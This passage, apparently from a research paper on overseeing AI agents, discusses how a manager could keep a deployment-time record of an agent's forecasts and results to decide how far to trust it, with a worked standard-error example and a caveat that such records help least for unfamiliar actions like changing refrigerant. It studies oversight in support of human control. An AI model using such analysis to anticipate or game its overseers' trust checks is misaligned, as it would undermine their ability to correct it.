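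During deployment, the manager could keep a record of forecasts and results and use it to decide how far to trust an agent that is no longer being trained. This creates no new training incentive unless the developer later trains on the record. It also lets the manager measure what the Bayesian example has to assume. If 79% of 50 approved actions turned out well, the standard error would be about six percentage points, so the manager could be fairly confident that the true rate was above two thirds. This use of a record is also untested for justified approval, and it helps least with unfamiliar actions, where the overseer needs it most. For example, fifty accurate forecasts about compressor schedules give the manager little reason to trust the agent's first proposal to change the refrigerant.
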